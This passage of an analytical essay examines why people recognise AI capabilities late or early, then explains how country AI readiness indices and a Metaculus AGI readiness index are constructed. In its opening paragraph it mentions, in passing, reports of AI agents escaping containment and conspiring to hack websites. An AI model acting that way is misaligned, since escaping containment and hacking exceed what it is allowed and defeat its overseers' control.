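In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accused people who still doubted AI of running a shell game, repeatedly changing what would convince them. Twenty years earlier, he writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that there would be warning signs before AI could take over the world, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems. They would have added, "Wake me up when *that* happens!" Aaronson thinks it has now happened. His own test is whether the past few weeks' news, sent back twenty years, would have looked like the start of a singularity, meaning runaway technological change driven by AI. He thinks it plainly would have.

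The charge is strong against Aaronson's own former position, and he admits he was wrong. It is weaker against sceptics in general because he cites no dated statements from them. If one sceptic was waiting for a machine to win at Go and another for a machine to prove a famous theorem, sceptics as a group can seem to keep changing their minds even though neither person has. There was also some room to argue that Aaronson's conditions had not quite been met because, as he notes, the Navier–Stokes solution covers fluids with an external force acting on them and leaves the case without one unresolved. The Riemann proof in November made that objection much less important.

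After the Riemann proof, the sport and culture website Defector published an article arguing that it is reasonable to move the goalposts when everything is changing. Its writer is mostly describing a change in his expectations, since he now thinks that AI could solve problems he once considered safe from it. Nobody should object to that. Aaronson is complaining about people who change their standard for being impressed without changing their expectations.

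Changing the standard can also be right, because a test of intelligence is usually a proxy for something broader. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue proved them wrong by beating the world champion even though it could do nothing but play chess. Researchers then had good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, though denying that the computer played chess well would have been evading the evidence.

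There was never one agreed set of criteria to meet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely agreed about what the model did but disputed whether it counted. Because the term is so loose, honest revision of the criteria is more likely, but evasion is also harder to prove.

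A reasonable rule is to accept a revised test if the person proposing it:

- concedes that the system passed the old test;
- names something the old test was meant to indicate and shows that the system lacks it;
- fixes the new test, and the result that would change their mind, before the next system attempts it.

Dropping chess meets the first two conditions easily. The suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought fails the second unless there is evidence for it other than AI having helped to solve it. LeCun's point that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours is more promising, because it identifies a specific ability, learning from little experience, that developers could test. To meet the third condition, he would have to say what he would conclude if a machine managed it.

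The rule should apply equally to people who lower the standard. If someone once defined AGI as the ability to do most paid work, and now says it has arrived because an AI agent built one popular app, they should also explain the change.

### Waiting for others to react

People may notice a capability and still hesitate to say so. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) bases this argument on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of students who were alone, but by 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it became thick enough to make them cough.

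If each student had acted independently with a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, all three would have stayed silent in about 1.6 per cent of groups (0.25³), and at least one would have reported it in about 98 per cent. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attributes the silence to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm, sees the others looking calm and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that no event will make it socially safe to worry about AGI in this way, and that anyone who waits for one will wait until it is too late to help much. He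 adds that even inventors can be badly wrong about timing. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later.

Grace (2021) accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people slower to respond to danger, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where customers had been especially unwilling to leave. Grace isn't sure how well social awkwardness explains this, and much of her other evidence is anecdotal, including a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms.

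In Grace's view, people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few of them risk looking foolish. A reader's summary posted with her essay *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and recombinant DNA among the risks that prompted considerable caution without any single moment when worry became acceptable. Where Yudkowsky describes a choice between acting now and waiting forever, Grace describes a choice of when to act as the evidence grows. She thinks people should act somewhat earlier than feels comfortable, to correct for everyone's reluctance to seem afraid.

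The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better, though not perfectly. Warnings accumulated over several months, and no single event settled the argument. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace AI development, perhaps because they had been waiting for someone else to go first, though they may also have had commercial reasons. The share of the public who told pollsters that AI was moving too fast was about the same in June and September. Such polls would not necessarily reveal pluralistic ignorance, because respondents answer in private. To detect it, pollsters should ask people both what they think of AI and what they think most others would say. If most people are worried but believe that most others are not, Yudkowsky's explanation is probably right.

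Grace also suggests that an alarm may help by giving people objective evidence to point to, so they don't have to defend their own judgement. A benchmark score from an independent tester could do the same for an official. She can say that the model crossed a threshold her department set last year, which is easier to defend than her own unease.

### Uneven ability

People normally judge what somebody can do from a few examples. If a new colleague handles a difficult contract well, it is safe to assume she can write a letter. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested how well this habit works for AI in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants a question and whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected nearly 19,000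 judgements across 79 kinds of task.

Participants generalised fairly well about people but much worse about language models, and they changed their minds more after a wrong answer than after a right one. The results also suggest that better models do not automatically earn accurate recognition. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them, because good answers to some questions led people to trust the model on others that it could not answer correctly.

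The same habit could produce late or early recognition, depending on what a person sees first. Someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may conclude that it cannot do mathematics, while someone who gets a good summary of a novel from it may trust it with a tax return. The models in the study are now old, but Ethan Mollick's trials of a much newer one suggest that AI's abilities are still very uneven.

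People's existing opinions of AI may also affect how they judge its work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people with some training in logic and 49 with none to rate two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI. More than half of each group rated the human text higher, while 31 per cent of those with training and 16 per cent of those without preferred the AI text. People who preferred the human text and people who preferred the AI text praised and criticised the same passages for opposite reasons. Those who preferred the AI text credited it with citing relevant studies, although AI had invented the references.

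The study concludes that people's opinions of AI's reasoning influenced their ratings. This is plausible, since about nine in ten guessed correctly which text AI had written. But in the first part of the study, participants gave their views on AI writing after rating the texts, so disliking the AI text may have lowered their opinion of AI. The study also used only one pair of texts, so the human text may simply have been better.

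*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which overestimating AI can do more damage than underestimating it. A worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each AI-assisted project. If she judges the AI accurately, a better system lets her spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If she underestimates it, she spends too long on each project, and her output rises more slowly as the AI improves. If she overestimates it, she may cut her effort so much that a better system reduces her total output.

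Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its reports, and an analyst checks every report and catches every mistake. Her firm then buys a better system with an error rate of 8 per cent. She believes the new rate is close to zero and stops checking. Although the AI has improved, 8 per cent of her reports now go out with mistakes, where none did before.

Qi and Wang's model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. They cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, and afterwards still believed they had saved time. The trial is good evidence that people can use a system for weeks without learning how much it helps them, but not of how useful AI is now, because it covered the tools of early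 2025.

### Limited exposure

A person who judges AI by the product she uses may be judging an old or weak version. In August 2025 Altman reported that, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day. Such models work through a problem at length before answering and were much better at mathematics and programming. After the release, the share rose to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among subscribers to the cheaper paid plan. So even then, more than nine in ten free users did not see on a given day what ChatGPT's strongest models could do.

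Most people also use chatbots for tasks on which a better model is hard to notice. A model that can prove new theorems may give much the same cooking advice as its predecessor. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues using OpenAI's data, found that about 700 million weekly users were sending some 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is an average of fewer than four messages a day per user, though some users sent far more. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and only about 4 per cent of messages concerned programming.

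Exposure probably explains the public's recognition of milestones better than that of officials or specialists, who can read test results or ask for a demonstration. It also applies better to everyday abilities than to mathematics, since hardly anyone will personally check the Riemann proof, even if they have a good chatbot on their phone.

A little experimental evidence suggests that direct use changes people's minds. *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, summarises a study in which participants exposed to ChatGPT questioned the human mind's unique abilities, including its capacity to feel. The finding about feeling suggests that exposure can lead people to recognise too much as well as too little. A better experiment would give a random half of the participants a month's access to a leading model, then ask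 everyone which tasks AI can do. If the group with access both overestimated and underestimated AI less often, exposure would be more useful than another information campaign.

### Misjudged growth

People are bad at predicting exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an imaginary pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five consecutive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index was growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which would take it to about 22,000. In tasks of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved their answers. In a later study, Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that giving people more data points did not improve their predictions either,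 so following every new AI release may not help people much in predicting AI progress.

The same mistake would matter for AI if its abilities grew in a similar way. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete takes one hour, and that length doubles every six months. After three years it will be 64 hours. Someone who sees it grow by an hour in the first six months, and expects the same increase every six months, will predict seven hours.

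This is a good explanation of why people forecast milestones too late, but a poor one of why they fail to accept something that has already happened. It also fits poorly with the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants underestimated AI but were too optimistic about clean energy. Someone who doesn't extend an exponential curve may simply expect growth to slow, as it eventually does in most things. Participants in the pollution experiment had to continue a pattern, whereas AI forecasters also have to judge whether the pattern will last.

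### When recognition came too early

People have also credited AI with capabilities it did not have. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described his chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how quickly people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might eventually treat several hundred patients an hour.

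Anyone who knew how ELIZA worked learned to discount fluent conversation as evidence of understanding. That rule was excellent in 1966 but much less useful by the 2020s. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes discussion with a modern chatbot as undeniably human-like and cites studies in which chatbots shared some human biases and recognised emotional states. A fluent system may also be able to write software, so dismissing it because it is fluent is the opposite of the mistake ELIZA's admirers made.

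In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, an early learning machine, on a large IBM computer. After fifty attempts, the program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not make some basic distinctions, and research on neural networks became unfashionable for more than a decade.

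The Navy was badly wrong about what the perceptron could do and how soon the other abilities it predicted would follow, which was an obvious reason to distrust forecasts from people who build or fund a machine. But Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, had picked an approach that eventually worked. Today's leading AI systems, which can talk, see and write, are neural networks descended partly from the perceptron. Specialists who concluded that the whole approach was hopeless had inferred too much from the failure of one simple version.

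IBM's Watson is the most instructive case because its first achievement was real. In February 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon promoted the technology for medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a system to advise doctors on treatment, according to a University of Texas audit, then put it on hold without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors had trained largely on hypothetical patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

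A person who could answer thousands of quiz questions would probably learn medicine quickly, and buyers naturally expected the same of Watson. Vafa and colleagues later studied this kind of inference. The right lesson is only that a contest result does not establish that a system can do a job. People who instead learned to ignore every public demonstration would have been poorly prepared for AlphaGo.

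It is hard to know how much these episodes contributed to later lags. Few people who underrate AI today have heard of the perceptron, and a hospital manager let down by Watson has better reasons for caution than a newspaper reader who only remembers the advertising. The effect is most likely among specialists and professional buyers. In each case, asking for an operational criterion would have protected them better than general scepticism, because it would have exposed the false claims without requiring them to reject the true ones.

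### The case for slow recognition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the strongest reason to doubt that a delayed response is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, useful applications, and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. They argue, as they do in *AGI is not a milestone*, that most economic effects have to wait for organisations to change. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

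They note that in August 2024, about 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The first figure alone would suggest that work is about to change rapidly, but the second suggests a slow start. On this account, a school that ignores a new benchmark record and waits for tested products acts sensibly. Calling its delay a "lag" implies that it should have reacted on the day of the record, when there was almost nothing for it to do.

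Recognising a capability does not require anyone to act on it. A head teacher can accept that AI has proved a famous theorem and still decide not to change next year's timetable. But if she says that AI cannot do mathematics, she is wrong, even if the mistake has not yet harmed her school.

The objection also depends on AI's effects arriving through wide adoption, and some do not. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did not require thousands of firms to redesign their procedures. Defector's writer worries that AI might find a fast way to factor large numbers, which would undermine much of the encryption that protects passwords and messages. Nobody has announced such a method, but if one existed, a single capable group could do serious harm with it before most organisations had heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that defenders can use AI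 too, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do. This is reassuring only if defenders know what AI can do and start early enough.

Slow adoption helps institutions prepare only if they recognise the capability soon enough. A regulator that needs three years to write safety rules for AI in hospitals can finish them in a five-year gap between capability and adoption. If it spends the first four years doubting the capability, it has only one year left to write them.

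Narayanan and Kapoor's later position allows for this. In November 2025 they published a statement in the magazine Asterisk with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was, but both recommended that governments build the capacity to track what AI companies are developing, and watch for progress inside those companies speeding up rapidly.

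## How country readiness indices are built

A government that accepts that AI has changed still needs to know whether its institutions can cope, and many governments consult country readiness indices to find out. Two of the broadest are the AI Preparedness Index (AIPI), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the Government AI Readiness Index, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled for the consultancy Oxford Insights. Both are composite indices, whose compilers scale, weight and combine many indicators into one score.

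### From a definition to a ranking

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre. Its advice covers seven decisions that every compiler has to make:

1. Define readiness. A country that is ready to use AI in its tax offices may not be ready for AI-assisted tax fraud.
2. Pick indicators. Compilers often need proxies, because few countries record things like how many officials can check an AI system's work.
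3. Fill gaps, by estimating missing values or leaving a country out.
4. Scale the indicators, since nobody can add years of schooling to broadband subscriptions.
5. Weight them.
6. Combine them into one score.
7. Rank the countries.

For scaling, many compilers use the min-max formula:

scaled value = (x − min) ÷ (max − min)

Here x is the country's figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures in the sample. Suppose broadband subscriptions range from 2 to 52 per 100 people. A country with 27 subscriptions per 100 people scores (27 − 2) ÷ (52 − 2), or 0.50. If the leading country then reaches 62, a country still at 27 scores only 0.42. Min-max scores are therefore relative, and a single extreme country can shift everyone else's. When a low figure is good, as with the cost of internet access, the compiler reverses the scale.

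The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal weights, which imply that every indicator matters equally. As an example, it applies five weighting methods to the same data for 23 countries from the UN's Technology Achievement Index. Finland came first or joint first under every method, but Norway came 5th when each country received the weights most favourable to it and 16th when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs.

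Compilers usually combine the weighted scores with one of two averages. If x₁ to xₙ are the scores and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, then:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With two equally weighted scores, the arithmetic mean is half their sum and the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

### How the choice of average can reverse a ranking

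Suppose country A has excellent digital infrastructure and poor regulation, while country B is middling at both.

| Country | Infrastructure | Regulation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A scores higher on the arithmetic mean and B on the geometric mean, although the data are the same. Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained in one area fully makes up for a point lost in another, however weak the second area already is. Strength can also offset weakness under the geometric mean, but the weaker an area is, the more points it takes elsewhere to make up for a point lost there.

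The two averages also give A's government different incentives. Under the arithmetic mean, adding 0.10 to either pillar raises its score to 0.65. Under the geometric mean, adding 0.10 to infrastructure raises the score from 0.52 to 0.55, while adding it to regulation raises the score to 0.60. A government that wants a higher rank therefore has good reason to improve regulation first if the index uses the geometric mean.

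Small changes in weights can also reverse the ranking. If the compiler keeps the arithmetic mean but reduces the weight on infrastructure from 50 to 46 per cent, B moves ahead. The OECD handbook also describes methods that allow no compensation, because they count only which country leads on each indicator. With equal weights, A and B would tie under these methods.

The right assumption depends on what the index is for. Some substitution is plausible when a country wants to adopt AI, since its firms can rent computing power abroad if there is little at home. Substitution is much less plausible when something goes wrong. Fast networks do not help a hospital whose staff cannot tell that its diagnostic software has started making mistakes, and they may make matters worse by spreading the software to more hospitals. Neither average can represent this harm, because better infrastructure always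 raises the score in both.

### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The IMF index covers 174 economies as of 2023, using data from eight institutions, including the World Bank, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum. The compilers scale each indicator by the min-max formula, average the indicators within each of four dimensions, and then average the four dimensions. Because every dimension counts for a quarter of the total, an indicator in a dimension with few indicators has much more influence than one in a dimension with many.

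| Dimension | Indicators listed | Examples | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, secure servers, postal reliability | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, retraining, social protection | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, AI-related papers and patents, tariffs | 4.2% |
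| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Whether the law adapts to digital business; quality of government | 12.5% |

One line on quality of government combines two measures, and the last weight would be 8.3 per cent if the compilers counted them separately. Either way, one survey question about whether the law keeps up with digital business counts for at least three times as much as the number of broadband subscriptions. All the data in the regulation dimension come from perception surveys.

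Hardly any of the indicators concern AI directly. The IMF explains that a reliable postal service depends on logistics, digital technology and skilled workers, which AI adoption also needs. Postal reliability is a reasonable proxy for a country's general competence. Fixed telephone lines are a weaker indicator, because a country that went straight to mobile phones scores lower for lacking an obsolete technology.

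As a check, the compilers also set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method based on how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. The weights within each dimension are therefore less of a concern. The check does not test the choice of indicators, and because both versions add the parts together, it could not reveal a reversal like the one between A and B.

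In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, because each had data for fewer than a quarter of the indicators in at least one dimension. This rule is lenient, since a country can still receive a score with nearly three-quarters of the indicators in a dimension missing.

Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) were among the top scorers when the IMF put its AI Preparedness Index online in June 2024, while China came 31st and India 72nd, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, because so many of the indicators reflect subjective assessments, and recommends using it to identify areas for improvement. World Bank researchers compare each country's score with what its economic structure would predict, which identifies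 poorer countries that do unusually well.

### Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights' 2025 Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Earlier editions assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Iida and colleagues replaced this focus with a broader question, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They argue that governments also promote AI in the wider economy and have to limit its harms.

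The weights in the table below were calculated from the published scores and reproduce the published totals of countries such as the United States, France and Brazil to within 0.01 point.

| Pillar | What it is meant to capture | Implied weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A clear national AI policy, with resources behind it | 10% | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Governance | Principles and practices that protect rights | 15% | 82.5 | 91.1 |
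| AI infrastructure | Computing power, networks and data | 25% | 91.8 | 78.4 |
| Public sector adoption | Testing and expanding AI in government | 15% | 92.9 | 49.0 |
| Development and diffusion | AI industry, skills and use across the economy | 25% | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| Resilience | Handling AI's social, economic, environmental and security effects | 10% | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| **Total** | | | **88.4** | **76.3** |

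The United States came first, followed by France (80.8) and the United Kingdom (77.8). The next five, from the Netherlands in 4th place to China in 8th, are less than one point apart, so their order means little. If the six pillars were weighted equally, the top three would stay the same, but Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th and China would fall to 12th.

China scores 49 on public sector adoption, and this pillar accounts for more than half of its gap with the United States. Iida and colleagues say that China's position probably understates its capabilities, partly because outsiders have limited access to data on how it uses AI. The 49 may therefore be due more to missing data than to a lack of services. If China scored 75 on that pillar and nothing else changed, it would rank third.

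The index combines the pillars with an arithmetic mean, and a geometric mean would change some rankings. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th, just ahead of Austria, but scores only 43 for resilience, against Austria's 80. With a geometric mean and the same weights, Austria would overtake it. A geometric mean would also cause a problem lower in the ranking, where 18 countries score zero for policy capacity. Because it multiplies the pillar scores, all 18 would score zero overall, and Bolivia, in 139th place, would tie with South Sudan, in 194th. A compiler who wanted to use a geometric mean would first have to decide whether a country with no measurable AI policy should get no credit for its schools and networks.

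The 2024 and 2025 rankings are not comparable because the method changed. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to *Data Critique*, a web page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. Under the new method, China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th. Iida and colleagues describe Spain as making good progress, but the change of method could account for much of its rise. To separate Spain's progress from the effect of the new method, they would have to recalculate the 2024 scores by the 2025 method.

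Errors can also change countries' ranks. Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition with incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced it in January. Before the correction, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the Philippines ranked 49th and China 6th. The corrected ranks were 43rd and 8th, and Taiwan dropped from 26th to 31st. A rise of seven places to 49th implies that the Philippines had been 56th, so its corrected rise was 13 places, but the corrected report still gives the rise as seven. Oxford Insights had also reissued *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) with minor corrections after two weeks. It deserves credit for publishing corrections, but officials who quoted their country's rank in December 2025 may never have seen the new one.

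### What the indices measure

In *Are we ready for AI?* (2025), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati distinguishes between readiness, the capacity to adopt AI, and preparedness, the capacity to adapt to its effects. He classes the IMF index as a measure of preparedness, focused on whether a society could survive disruption. The IMF describes the focus as preparedness for AI adoption, and the indicators fit this description. Retraining policies and social protection, the two indicators that deal most directly with displaced workers, together make up about 4.5 per cent of the score. No indicator records whether a country has a plan for AI failures, can investigate them, or could detect criminals using AI.

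Oxford Insights has gone further by adding a pillar for resilience, which includes preparing for risks to national security, but it carries only a tenth of the weight. A country whose resilience score fell from 80 to 40 would lose four points overall and could recover them by gaining 16 points on AI infrastructure. The resilience scores are also hard to interpret. Kenya scores higher than Canada and the Netherlands, and Iida and colleagues mention that Kenya is the only country in Sub-Saharan Africa in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Membership may give Kenya useful advice, but it is not evidence that Kenyan banks could withstand a surge in AI-assisted fraud. Emergency exercises or forecasts of specific events would provide more direct evidence.

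Levy Yeyati also compared the indices with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation among five of them was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when he added two more. He attributes the disagreement to five faults:

- different definitions of readiness;
- data that miss informal innovation and work in languages other than English;
- indicators that lag behind the technology;
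- the same yardstick for rich and poor countries;
- political pressure to score well.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because indices that measure different things ought to give different rankings. Of the five indices, the OECD's Going Digital isn't specifically about AI, and one from Stanford covers only 36 countries and concentrates on research. The average correlation of only 0.58 between the innovation and research parts of six indices is more worrying, since those parts are meant to measure much the same thing.

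The Oxford Insights and IMF indices, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.93. This could mean that both measure AI readiness well, or that both mostly measure how rich and well administered a country is. Levy Yeyati says that the indices' correlations with income per person are mostly weak, but those he gives for their innovation components, 0.59 for Oxford Insights and 0.70 for the IMF, are not. His comparison also predates Oxford Insights' change of method. China now ranks 23 places higher in that index than in the IMF's, so the two may agree less than they did. Agreement between them would not show that either predicts how a country will cope.

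Levy Yeyati's most serious charge is that governments "invest for the index". A published strategy is easier for a compiler to find than a clinic that uses AI well, which gives ministers a reason to publish one. Switzerland, for example, ranks 26th overall and is well ahead of Nigeria on four of the other five pillars, but it scores 39 for policy capacity against Nigeria's 80.5. Raising that score alone to 90 would move Switzerland up to 15th, even if no Swiss citizen benefited. The incentive is clear, but Levy Yeyati offers little evidence of how much money governments have wasted in this way.

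He also argues that the indices undervalue Latin America. Uruguay fits his argument fairly well. In Oxford Insights' 2025 edition, it scores 83 for public sector adoption, well above the United Kingdom's 69. But it scores only 31 for development and diffusion, which has a larger weight, and it ranks 55th overall. Whether that is unfair depends on how readiness is defined. A small country can serve its citizens well with AI built in other countries, but it may have less say over how that AI works or whether it remains available.

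Compilers have answers to some of these objections. Iida and colleagues say they don't prescribe one route to readiness, and that they count voluntary guidelines as well as laws. The OECD handbook accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, but argues that an index can still be valid if the compiler is open about the whole process and tests how much it affects the results. It also quotes the UN's defence of its Human Development Index, that poor data are a reason to improve the data, not to abandon the index. In February 2026, the OECD (2026) published its own index, using indicators specific to AI, so it doesn't have to infer readiness from telephone lines. The index's stated purpose is to measure national AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's recommendation on AI, so it too is only partly about coping with failures.

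### Diagnosis without a ranking

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology to diagnose a country's situation without ranking it against others. Because assessors don't need to produce a single score, they can report that a country has good networks and a weak regulator without deciding how far the networks make up for the regulator.

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between people who combine indicators into a single number and people who think compilers should stop once they have a good set of indicators. Supporters of combining them argue that a single number attracts press coverage, which in turn gets politicians' attention. Opponents object that the weights are arbitrary. Both are right, and the better choice depends on who will use the result. A ranking is more useful to a newspaper, but a minister deciding what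 to fund needs to know which part of the system is weak, because two countries with the same total may need opposite remedies.

As a compromise, Levy Yeyati proposes assessing every country on the same foundations and then on modules suited to its priorities, such as innovation or social resilience. He suggests a 12-month trial in Latin America. The modules would make the results more relevant to each government but harder to compare. A government allowed to choose its own modules would also be tempted to pick those on which it already does well. An outside body could reduce that temptation by choosing the modules before anyone had seen the scores.

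## Indicators of readiness for far more capable AI

Country indices mostly measure things that already exist, such as networks and published strategies. Readiness for AGI is harder to measure, because nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which institutions will have to respond first. A few groups have proposed indicators, ranging from specific laws to whether people still make their own decisions.

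### The AGI Readiness Index

Metaculus designed its AGI Readiness Index in November 2024 at a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. The platform had already opened ten starter questions, on subjects from governance to energy demand, and invited people to suggest better ones (Metaculus, *The Curve*, 2024).

Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and say which three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. According to Hickman (2025), in *Announcing Indexes*, they spent the rest of the session making the questions precise and discarding the weaker ones. Each participant then had ten points to distribute, and eight questions came out on top. Two tied for first place:

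- legislation that requires AI companies to comply with their responsible scaling policies, submit to third-party audits and be transparent;
- a public list of AI safety incidents.

A responsible scaling policy is a company's own plan for which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable.

The oracle prompt affects what the index measures. Participants had little reason to ask an oracle something they already knew, so they had reason to prefer questions with uncertain answers. Such questions are good for finding out whether the outlook is changing, but worse for finding out how well prepared society is, because they can leave out serious weaknesses that everyone knows about. For example, if everybody at the workshop had been certain that hospitals would have no plan for AI failures in 2030, nobody would have asked an oracle about it.

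Hickman took part of the idea from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), in which experts were asked to link forecasting questions in simplified networks. Researchers can then pick the questions whose answers would reveal most about a bigger one, such as how dangerous AI is. This method works best when the bigger question is strictly defined, which "Will we be ready?" is not. Metaculus skipped this step to save time, and Hickman accepts that the weights in an index may be "vibes-based". The weights in this index reflect what some attendees of one AI conference thought important.

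### From forecasts to one number

Metaculus users forecast each question, and the platform combines their forecasts into a number between −100 and 100. Hickman describes it as a weighted average in which the author of the index also decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the score. She gives no formula, but this one fits her description:

index = 100 × Σ w·d·(2p − 1) ÷ Σ w

Here w is a question's weight and p is the forecast probability of "yes". The direction, d, is 1 if "yes" is good news and −1 if it is bad. Σ is the sum over all the questions. If forecasters give every question a 50 per cent chance, the score is zero.

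The following example is invented.

| Question | Weight (w) | Probability of "yes" (p) | Direction (d) | w·d·(2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a law require outside audits? | 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Will the government rehearse an AI emergency every year? | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Will a company hide a serious AI accident for over a month? | 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **10** | | | **2.8** |

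The index is 100 × 2.8 ÷ 10, or 28. If forecasters lower the first probability from 0.7 to 0.5, that question contributes nothing and the index falls to 12. The index can therefore change a lot when forecasters revise their expectations, even if no law or institution has changed.

A score near zero can mean that forecasters have no idea about any of the questions, or that they are sure half will turn out well and half badly. The score also doesn't show how far the final result could be from it. Suppose eight equally weighted questions each have a 50 per cent chance of turning out well. If they are independent, the final score will typically land within about 35 points of zero. If all eight depend on whether Congress passes one law, it will be either −100 or 100. It therefore matters that participants at the workshop disagreed about how closely their questions were linked.

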